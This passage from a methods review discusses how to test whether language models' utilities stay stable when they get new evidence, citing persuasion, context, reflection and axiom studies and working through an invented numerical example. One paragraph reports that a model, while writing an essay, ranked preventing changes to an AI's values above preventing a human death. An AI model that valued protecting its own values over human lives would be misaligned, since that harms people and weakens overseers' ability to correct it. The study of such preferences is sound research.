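| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |

These comparisons don't include a condition in which the model answers twice with nothing added in between. GPT-5's figure of 1.7% after research suggests that its answers to the survey questions hardly vary by chance, because random variation would have appeared there too. The figures for behaviour never fall below 8%, even after research, so a larger part of them could be noise.

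Geng and colleagues conclude that stated beliefs and behaviour shift together but only partly match. During persuasion, stated answers changed mostly in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. Even if the same percentage of answers and actions had changed, that wouldn't prove a close link, since they could have changed on different questions.

Some of these shifts could be reasonable. Banning single-use plastics is an act with uncertain results, like buying the bathing suit in Savage's picnic example, so a book with relevant facts could rationally change a model's view of it. A debate could also rationally change a model's view on moving a ventilator to another patient if it supplies chances of survival that the dilemma left out. If the dilemma already states what will happen to each patient, new facts about survival should not change the model's view.

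The persuasion results suggest that facts were only part of the cause. GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its answers when the other model relied on information, 65.7% when it appealed to empathy, and 64.4% when it cited support from high-status people. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answers slightly more often after empathy (29.3%) than after information (27.2%). If facts had caused most of the changes, information should have been more effective relative to the other appeals, although an appeal to empathy can contain facts and an expert's support is some evidence.

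After the models read a political text, their stated answers moved towards its side, whether conservative or progressive. One of the texts was *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a conservative policy programme. A careful reader would expect such a document to present the best case for its own side and would give it less weight for that reason. Geng and colleagues didn't measure whether the models discounted it in this way.

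Geng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of information from that of general framing. For each survey question, they removed the 10 to 200 most closely related sentences from the reading, and the shifts mostly remained. Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its answers on the questions chosen for this test after reading the full conservative texts, and 83.3% to 90.0% after reading them with sentences removed. They conclude that the shifts were not mainly caused by access to specific relevant information.

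The other half of the test weakens that conclusion, because Grok 4 changed 76.7% to 90.0% of its answers when it read only the related sentences. The relevant information was nearly enough by itself. Removing 200 of the thousands of sentences in an 80,000-word book also leaves most of its argument in place. The percentages are rough, because each rests on only about 30 combinations of text and question.

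Length alone probably does not explain the changes in answers. In a comparison of four texts, longer extracts from the conservative ones generally produced more changes, while the progressive ones changed answers early or not at all. An equally long book on an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would have tested the effect of length directly.

### The task around the question

A model's choices can also change when the added text contains no argument. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task a model is doing when it makes a choice, which they call the deployment context. Five models chose between outcomes with no stated task, or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For each context, the models compared every pair of 50 outcomes, and the researchers fitted separate Thurstonian utilities with "no change"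 fixed at zero.

The overall ranking barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between pairs of contexts. But on average, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Rankings were least stable for outcomes involving animals, human lives and the model itself. For example, when writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of seven regions. It did so for none of the regions when writing a news article.

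For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of five ratios between their utilities was 2.47 times the lowest. Because it compares extremes, this figure is larger than the typical difference between two contexts, which was a factor of 1.55. Some of either figure must be sampling noise, and ratios become erratic when the utility in the denominator is close to zero.

In a separate experiment with better controls, Llama 3.3 70B judged which of two countries had better vibes, was more democratic, and so on. Changing the task altered its choices significantly in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the question and 5% for changing the temperature. Noise and wording therefore can't explain most of the effect.

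Trhlik and colleagues leave open the possibility that the models were choosing what would suit an article or a school essay, while what they would choose otherwise stayed the same. They also argue that a question with no stated task is itself a context. It was the second most unusual of their five contexts, after Reddit, so answers to bare questions are a poor guide to what a model will choose in other settings.

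Mazeika and colleagues seem to have found the opposite when they placed their preference questions after software-engineering logs. Each log contained part of a program, a problem to fix and the model's solution. The utilities measured after these logs for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly with those measured by direct questions. For seven randomly chosen outcomes, the utilities also stayed nearly constant when measured at ten points along the logs.

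The two studies agree about the overall ranking, since Trhlik and colleagues' correlation of 0.96 is also strong. The studies also differ in the contexts they used. A bug in a plotting library is irrelevant to whether to save a child, while writing for a newspaper gives a model an audience and a reason to choose differently. A software log is therefore a good control for text length, but preferences that stay stable after one could still change with the task.

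The *Utility Engineering* team has also said that giving a model different personas changes its values, as they expected. The paper's five robustness checks don't include personas, so they don't measure the size of this effect. A persona tells the model to answer as someone else, which changes whose preferences the question is about. A test of how new evidence affects preferences should therefore keep the system prompt and the task the same throughout.

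Long coding sessions can change how a model talks about its preferences. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added an unrelated question, such as "What's your favorite programming language?", to real sessions with coding assistants and compared the answers with those given after meaningless filler of the same length. A model that said it had no preferences after the filler might pick Python after the real session and explain why. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant style. For 17 of 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session. The change usually appeared early and did not build up steadily.

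This is consistent with the stable utilities. A model that disclaims any preference in free text still has to pick A or B in a forced choice, so it could become more willing to name a favourite without changing its ranking. The results also show why one control text may not be enough. The real session seems to have had an effect beyond that of filler alone, but shuffled and unrelated sessions had similar effects. Ding and colleagues therefore attribute the change to real coding material in general rather than to the history of any one session.

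### When the model can see its first answer

In a simple before-and-after test, a researcher asks a model about R and S, pastes in the report and asks again, so the model can see its first answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested what difference this makes. They asked models which of two latitudes was right for a given city. In a second message, they either left the first answer visible or replaced it with "xx", and added advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank.

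Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice was blank, it never changed a visible answer but sometimes changed a hidden one. Blank advice contains no new information, so these changes show how often answers change because of sampling and small differences in the prompt.

When the researchers replaced Gemma's first answers with wrong ones in an easier task, picking the even number, it changed 74.5% of them, so it wasn't simply copying. The effect of seeing the first answer also depended on whose answer it was. When the prompt attributed the answer to a different model, Gemma changed it about equally often whether it was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%).

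Opposing advice had a very large effect. Gemma switched 85.0% of the time when its first answer was hidden, and 39.2% even when it was visible. Whether it should have switched depends on its confidence c in the first answer and the adviser's accuracy a. If the adviser's errors are independent of the model's, then after opposing advice the odds that the first answer is right are

c(1 − a) / ((1 − c)a),

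so the model should switch only when c is less than a. With hidden answers, it switched at much higher levels of confidence:

| Accuracy of the advice | Should switch if confidence is below | Switched more than half the time if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row is the most telling because an adviser who is right half the time on a two-way question provides no information, so the model should never have switched because of that advice. Overall, when answers were hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' theorem, while supporting advice moved it 1.10 times as far.

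GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed visible answers less often than hidden ones, and GPT-4o gave opposing advice too much weight. Kumaran and colleagues couldn't measure whether o1-preview did the same with opposing advice because they had no access to its output probabilities. These are all older models, so a tester should check whether a current one behaves the same way.

This asymmetry affects the comparison between favourable and unfavourable reports. A model that starts with S may overreact to the favourable report, which opposes its choice, and respond normally to the unfavourable one. The average of the two changes would then show a shift towards R that looks like an effect common to both reports, even though it has nothing to do with their length or topic. Including some questions on which the model starts with R would reveal the problem, because the apparent shift would reverse on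 those questions.

Asking a model the same question twice in one conversation, before and after it reads a report, measures how it revises an answer it has already given. Asking in fresh conversations, some with the report and some without, measures how the report changes the answer. Fresh conversations are the better test of whether preferences depend on evidence in the right way. A single conversation is closer to how people use assistants, and a tester interested in that setting can run it twice, once with the first answer visible and once with it hidden.

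If the evidence has to arrive during a long conversation, Ding and colleagues' method keeps the test question from influencing the rest of the conversation. They copy it up to a certain point, ask the question in the copy and then discard the copy, so the original continues without the question.

A model's earlier answers to other questions can also affect its response. *AMEL* (2026) tests this by giving models a history of 5 to 50 yes-or-no judgements before each new item. The histories are 90% "yes", 90% "no", or evenly split. Longer one-sided histories did not produce more bias than shorter ones. *Drift No More?* (2025) similarly argues that a model's drift away from a user's instructions can settle at a stable level. Asking each preference question in its own conversation is therefore safer than keeping conversations short, which does not reliably prevent the bias.

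### Changes of mind without new facts

Savage switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 after he rewrote the lottery, although he had learned nothing new about the prizes or the chances of winning them. Reflection like this can change a preference without new evidence about the options.

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, ran an early test of whether language models that examined their own preferences would choose to change them. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to compare the cards in 50 random sets of six from the deck-building game *Dominion*. If a model's answers contained a cycle, they showed it the cycle and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove it. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5 Turbo and always chose to remove those it was shown, under all six versions of the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes kept its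 cycles.

The prompt gave GPT-4 no new information about the cards, only about its own answers. The change it chose could be rational, since cyclic preferences expose an agent to money pumps. But a model may also answer yes because the question makes a cycle sound like a defect. The six versions included both "keep" and "remove", which rules out a simple habit of answering yes but not deference to the suggestion that something is wrong. A useful control would show the model consistent preferences and ask whether to modify them.

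The procedure also ended when the model said it would remove the cycle. Asking about the same cards again would show whether its choices actually changed. Intending to remove a cycle also doesn't determine which preferences to keep, because reversing any one preference in a three-way cycle removes it, and each reversal leaves a different ranking.

Later work has made the result harder to interpret. If Chawla and colleagues are right that a cycle can come from a mixture of several consistent rankings, removing it could mean favouring one ranking over others that were equally consistent. GPT-4's removal of cycles would then be weaker evidence that reflection corrects mistakes. They also warn that different users might endorse different rankings, so combining them into one could lose something of value.

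*Think Again!* (2025) uses a more general prompt for reflection. It shows a model its previous answer to a question, then asks it to confirm or change the answer and explain why, without adding any facts. This is a useful comparison for a test of evidence, but seeing the previous answer may discourage the model from changing it. The prompt also includes an example in which the answer changes from a slight tax increase for high earners to a significant one, which might encourage a change. A cleaner version would ask the model to think carefully about R and S in a new conversation, without an earlier answer or examples.

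The tester can separate the effects of reflection and evidence by running four conditions, with and without the report and with and without the request to think carefully. In each condition, the tester should also ask the model how likely the treatment is to work. If careful thought alone moves the model from S to R while its stated probability stays at 0.40, the model has reconsidered how it weighs the payoffs. If the probability rises although the model has read no report, further reasoning about the same information has changed its belief, as He and colleagues found with forecasts and opinions. The effect of the report is the difference between the model's answers with and without it, in conversations that include the same request to think.

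## A complete test worked through with numbers

This example takes the treatment gamble through a complete test, from the baseline to the final comparison. As before, option R yields 100 if the treatment works and nothing if it doesn't, and option S yields 50 either way. All the results are invented.

### Predicting the choice

Before showing any evidence, the tester offers the model a sure 50 against tickets that pay 100 with various stated chances. Suppose the model's choices fit a utility equal to the amount paid, and that the same curve describes its choices about R:

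log-odds of choosing R = (EU(R) − EU(S)) / 10.

The model's stated probability that the treatment works is 0.40. This gives R an expected utility of 40, against 50 for S. The log-odds of choosing R are therefore −1, so the model should choose R 27% of the time, which matches the observed rate.

Next the tester shows the model a control text. The model's stated belief stays at 0.40, but it now chooses R 33% of the time. The log-odds of choosing R have risen from −1 to −0.71, so the context effect is 0.29.

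After the favourable report, the model states a belief of 0.55. This belief alone predicts log-odds of (55 − 50) / 10 = 0.5, or choosing R 62% of the time. Adding the context effect raises the log-odds to 0.79, or 69%. The model chooses R 68% of the time, so the tester can explain the rise from 27% without supposing that any utility changed.

The model's belief moved too little in response to the report, as in the models that Imran and colleagues tested. Given the model's own likelihoods, Bayes' theorem requires a belief of 0.667, at which the model would have chosen R 88% of the time. The model's choices still follow the belief it ended up with.

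It is important to ask for the belief after the control text as well. If the control text had raised the belief to 0.43, that increase alone would explain the rise to 33%. The 0.55 stated after the report would probably include the same small increase, so adding 0.29 would count it twice.

### Changing one number at a time

Now suppose the model chooses R 85% of the time after the report, rather than the predicted 69%, and everything else stays the same. A changed utility would explain the difference. If the utility of receiving nothing is fixed at 0 and the utility of receiving 100 is fixed at 100, the utility of a sure 50 would have to fall from 50 to 40.6. But the model would also choose R 85% of the time if it acted on a belief of 0.64 while stating 0.55, or if its choices became almost three times as sensitive to differences in expected utility.

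Suppose instead that the rate stays at 33%, the same as after the control text, even though the stated belief has risen by 15 points. This suggests that the stated belief does not guide the choice, but the rate would also be 33% if the utility of the sure 50 had risen to 65.

A framing effect can also look like a change in utility. If the tester used both option orders before the report but always lists R first afterwards, a bias of 0.6 log-odds towards the first option raises the rate of choosing R from 69% to 80%. Listing S first would give 55%. Averaging the two rates in log-odds gives the predicted 69%.

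### Control gambles

The tester can separate most of these explanations with gambles that the report cannot affect. The tickets from the baseline are suitable, because a trial report has no bearing on a ticket with a stated 40% chance of 100. After the report, the tester offers a sure 50 against a 40% ticket and a 55% ticket, each in its own conversation. In this example the control text affects the tickets as it affects R. The table shows how often the model would choose each gamble over the sure 50, with a stated belief of 0.55 in every row:

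| What happened after the report | R | 40% ticket | 55% ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the belief changed | 69% | 33% | 69% |
| The utility of a sure 50 fell to 40.6 | 85% | 56% | 85% |
| The stated belief does not guide the choice | 33% | 33% | 69% |
| The model leans towards the first option: gamble listed first / second | 80% / 55% | 47% / 21% | 80% / 55% |
| Choices became twice as sensitive to expected utility | 78% | 15% | 78% |

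If only the belief changed, R changes but the ticket results stay the same as under the control text. If the utility of money changed, the ticket results change too. If choices merely became more sensitive, the model chooses the 40% ticket less often, because it is worth less than the sure 50, and the 55% ticket more often, because it is worth more.

The row on sensitivity describes a real danger, because numbers in a report may prompt a model to calculate. *More Than Just Style* (2026), which compares models with contrasting personality types, added expected payoffs to gambles without changing the outcomes or probabilities. In Llama 3.1 8B, this changed 82.5% of choices under one personality and 50.0% under the other. A tester with no control gambles could easily mistake such a change for a response to evidence.

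### Points of indifference

A single comparison with a sure 50 becomes uninformative when the model nearly always gives the same answer. Varying the sure payment avoids this, and it also expresses the value of R as an amount of money:

| Sure payment | Chooses R before any text | Chooses R after the control text | Chooses R after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 73% | 78% | 94% |
| 40 | 50% | 57% | 86% |
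| 50 | 27% | 33% | 69% |
| 60 | 12% | 15% | 45% |
| 70 | 5% | 6% | 23% |

The model is indifferent where the rate crosses 50%. That happens at 40 before any text, at about 43 after the control text and at about 58 after the report. After the report, the model should also be indifferent at 43 for the 40% ticket and at 58 for the 55% ticket. If R matches the 55% ticket in this way, the model is acting as if the treatment has a 55% chance of working, which agrees with what it said.

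The model's choice rate may cross 50% more than once. Ajayi and colleagues found many dips in choice rates that should have risen steadily, and a dip near 50% can cause several crossings. If that happens, the tester should report the range from the lowest crossing to the highest.

A useful extra question is whether the model prefers R or the 40% ticket plus a sure 15. Both options are worth 55, so the model should choose each equally often. This question adapts the price test by Ford and colleagues. Its advantage here is that a text that makes the model keener on gambles in general should affect both options about equally.

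### What the controls leave open

Suppose the model chooses R 85% of the time after the report, while the tickets stay at 33% and 69%. The tickets then show no change in the utility of money. The model may be acting on a belief of 0.64 that it failed to state accurately, or it may still believe 0.55 but now value any payment 34% more in a world where the treatment works. The tickets cannot distinguish these explanations, because their payoffs don't depend on whether the treatment works. Asking the model what it would do with the money in each case might help, but its answer would also be a self-report.

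The control text may also fail to match the report. A text about road surfaces has the right length but, unlike the report, doesn't suggest that the user favours R. In their coin experiments, Li and colleagues used a closer match, with some added sequences that had equal numbers of heads and tails and the same format as the informative ones. The medical equivalent is a trial report whose result would be equally likely whether or not the treatment works. Such a report should leave a belief of 0.40 unchanged, but only if the model also assigns the result the same likelihood in both cases, so the tester has to ask for those likelihoods too.

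Finally, the prediction uses the same curve for R and for the tickets. A model might choose more erratically about R because it has to supply the probability itself. To check this, the tester can use several reports of different strengths, which produce several beliefs, and fit a separate curve to the choices about R.

### Could the test have detected a failure?

The observed 68% is close to the predicted 69%, but how strongly this supports stable utilities depends on how large a change the test could have missed.

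Suppose each rate comes from 200 independent answers. The rates after the control text and after the report then each have a standard error of about 0.15 in log-odds. If the change in stated belief has a standard error of 0.02, that adds another 0.20. Uncertainty about the slope of the curve might add 0.15. Combining the four gives

√(0.15² + 0.15² + 0.20² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.33.

The 95% interval for the utility of a sure 50 therefore runs from about 44 to 57. The utility would have to drop from 50 to about 41, roughly the change in the 85% example, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The test would detect a drop to 45 only about one time in three.

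Even with unlimited answers, the errors in the belief and the slope would keep the smallest reliably detectable change at about 7 points. The tickets don't have this limit because they don't require a stated belief. With 200 answers after each text, the 40% ticket alone can reveal a change of about 6 points, and with 800 answers it can reveal a change of 3.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, studies the slope of the choice curve itself. The paper uses the choice formula that Yamin and colleagues fitted to medical decisions, with α × EU(option) replacing the negative expected cost. Utilities run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best.

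At α = 0 the model chooses at random, and as α grows it chooses the best option more reliably. In the treatment example, α is 10. If it were 1, raising the belief from 0.40 to 0.55 would raise how often the model chooses R only from 47.5% to 51.2%, and the tester would need about 2,800 answers per condition to detect the rise. A model with such a low α could appear to have stable preferences simply because its choices barely change in response to anything.

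Helzner simulated agents with known beliefs, utilities and sensitivity, then tried to recover all three from the agents' choices. Sensitivity was fairly easy to recover, but beliefs and utilities were harder because a change in one can offset a change in the other. In theory, gambles with stated probabilities separate the two, but replacing 25 of 50 ordinary choices with such gambles reduced the uncertainty about utilities by only about 0.8%.

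That result is a reason for caution about control gambles, but they can still be useful. The simulated gambles were not designed to measure utilities precisely. Helzner suggests that it would work better to compare a certain middle outcome with an even chance of the best and the worst, as in the choice between a sure 50 and a 50% ticket. In the treatment test, the tester also repeats each ticket hundreds of times and asks the model for its belief directly. The tester should still simulate the planned design first, with a known change in utility built in, and count how often the analysis detects that change.

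Helzner also applied the method to two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to see whether a higher sampling temperature lowers α. Each model made 300 choices at each of five temperatures on each of two tasks. When GPT-4o decided which insurance claims to investigate, its α fell by an estimated 24.6 per unit of temperature. Claude's fell by an estimated 2.9 on the same task, with a 90% interval from a fall of 42.9 to a rise of 30.8. Helzner calculates that Claude's estimated fall would have needed to be about 36 to count as a detection, which is larger than even GPT-4o's. He therefore calls the result for Claude inconclusive, not evidence that temperature had no effect.

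Even 36 is optimistic for planning, because it is based on the estimate exactly equaling the true value. A real estimate would fall below the true value about half the time. With the same uncertainty, the true decline would have to be about 55 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The fitted value of α depends on which model of choice is assumed. Someone who dislikes unknown probabilities may look like an expected utility maximizer with pessimistic beliefs, or like one who chooses at random more often. Helzner therefore compares values of α only within one design and does not use them to rank language models by rationality.

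### Testing choices against a complete set of axioms

So far, the test has assumed a particular curve and particular utilities. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes avoiding such assumptions by using representation theorems. Under such a theorem, a set of choices satisfies certain axioms if and only if some utility function, some set of probabilities, or both together can explain it. A model can pass a check for cycles and still violate another requirement, but if its choices satisfy all the axioms, no further test of the same data can show that it violates that standard of rationality.

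De Finetti's theorem says that stated probabilities are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. Andrews turns this into a penalty equal to the largest guaranteed profit an opponent could make per dollar staked. The penalty is 0.05 for the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 in the earlier Dutch book, and zero for coherent probabilities.

For choices under uncertainty, Andrews uses a theorem by Echenique and Saito. The model divides a budget between claims that each pay 1 in a particular state. In an example based on the treatment, a W claim pays 1 if the treatment works and an F claim pays 1 if it fails. The model makes two purchases with a budget of 100 each time:

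| | Price of W | Price of F | W bought | F bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100 | 100 |
| Purchase 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 150 | 25 |

The model bought more of W when W became more expensive and less of F when F became cheaper. No single belief can explain both purchases if the utility of money is fixed and each extra unit of money adds no more utility than the one before. The payoff from W rose from 100 to 150 while its price rose by a factor of 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2. The payoff from F was higher in the first purchase, when its price was higher by a factor of 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25. The product of these two price ratios is 1.5, which violates the axiom because it is above 1.

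Andrews measures the violation using a number e between 0 and 1. One payoff counts as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by e. The penalty is 1 minus the largest e at which the violation disappears. Here 150 × e must not exceed 100, so the largest e is 0.667 and the penalty is 1 − 0.667 = 0.333.

Passing such a test on a few purchases means little. With a single purchase, every division of the budget passes, because some belief and utility function will always explain it. With the two sets of prices above, a model that divided each budget at random would pass 63% of the time. Andrews makes a similar point about an earlier test in which GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 for consistency in dividing budgets. That test offered only two goods and fairly few budgets, and Andrews expects richer problems to be more demanding. Before interpreting a pass, a tester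 should calculate how often random choices would pass the same test.

Echenique and Saito's axiom isn't enough to test responses to new evidence, because it assumes that beliefs stay the same across all the purchases. If the model read the favourable report between the two purchases in the table, buying more of W could be sensible, yet the pooled data would still fail. Testing the purchases before and after the report separately avoids this false alarm. But a model could pass both tests with different utility functions, which is the change the tester is looking for. The tester therefore has to check whether one utility function can explain both sets of purchases, with different beliefs before and after the report.

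The proposal also treats framing effects differently from the treatment test. Andrews recommends describing each problem in several ways and counting conflicts between the model's answers as violations. That is reasonable for a general penalty, particularly one meant for training. A stability test should report those conflicts separately. Otherwise, a model with a strong order effect would look as if its utilities had changed.

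### Has anyone run the whole test?

Three searches of arXiv found no complete study, meaning one that measures utilities and beliefs before and after new evidence, compares the evidence with control texts, varies the wording and order, and includes gambles that the evidence cannot affect. The searches could have missed a study published elsewhere. Andrews also reports that tests of language models against axioms like Echenique and Saito's "appear not to exist".

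Some of the studies described earlier use large parts of this design. Smolin and Wilder link beliefs to choices but add no new evidence. Akke and colleagues do add evidence, though they don't estimate utilities. Yamin and colleagues estimate the costs behind choices.

In a related approach, *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) supplies the utilities in varying wording and trains models to act on them without changing their underlying belief. A stability test instead changes the belief and checks that the utilities stay the same. The study also replaces a necessary utility with irrelevant text to see whether a model recognizes that it no longer has enough information to decide. A tester could adapt that check by leaving out R's payoff and seeing whether the model still chooses confidently.

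### What to report

Readers can judge a result only if they know exactly how the tester got it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It recommends using the tests to diagnose a particular trained system rather than as evidence that a language model has a stable utility function.

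The analysis matters as much as the prompts. An early draft of Helzner's study overstated three of its four temperature effects by 25%, because the code combined two incompatible formulas. Helzner corrected the figures, explained the error and published the code and data behind each result. The conclusions did not change, but readers could see why. A report on the treatment test should contain at least the following:

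| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact model name and version, dates of the test, temperature, reasoning setting, and any update between conditions |
| Prompts | Full text of every system prompt, question, report and control text, with all wordings, orders and labels, and what each option pays in every state |
| Samples | Number of prompts and of answers to each, whether each answer came from a fresh conversation, and how many replies were refusals or unreadable |
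| Conditions | Results before any text, after the control text and after each report, separately for R, for every ticket and for every sure payment |
| Belief measure | The question asked, whether the belief came from a stated number or from choices, the model's own likelihoods, and its belief after the control text |
| Planned analysis | The utilities, choice curve and predicted rates fixed before the evidence, the result that would count as a changed utility, and any later departures from the plan |
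| Uncertainty | Intervals that include errors in beliefs and in the curve, the smallest change the test could reliably detect, and how often random choices would pass |
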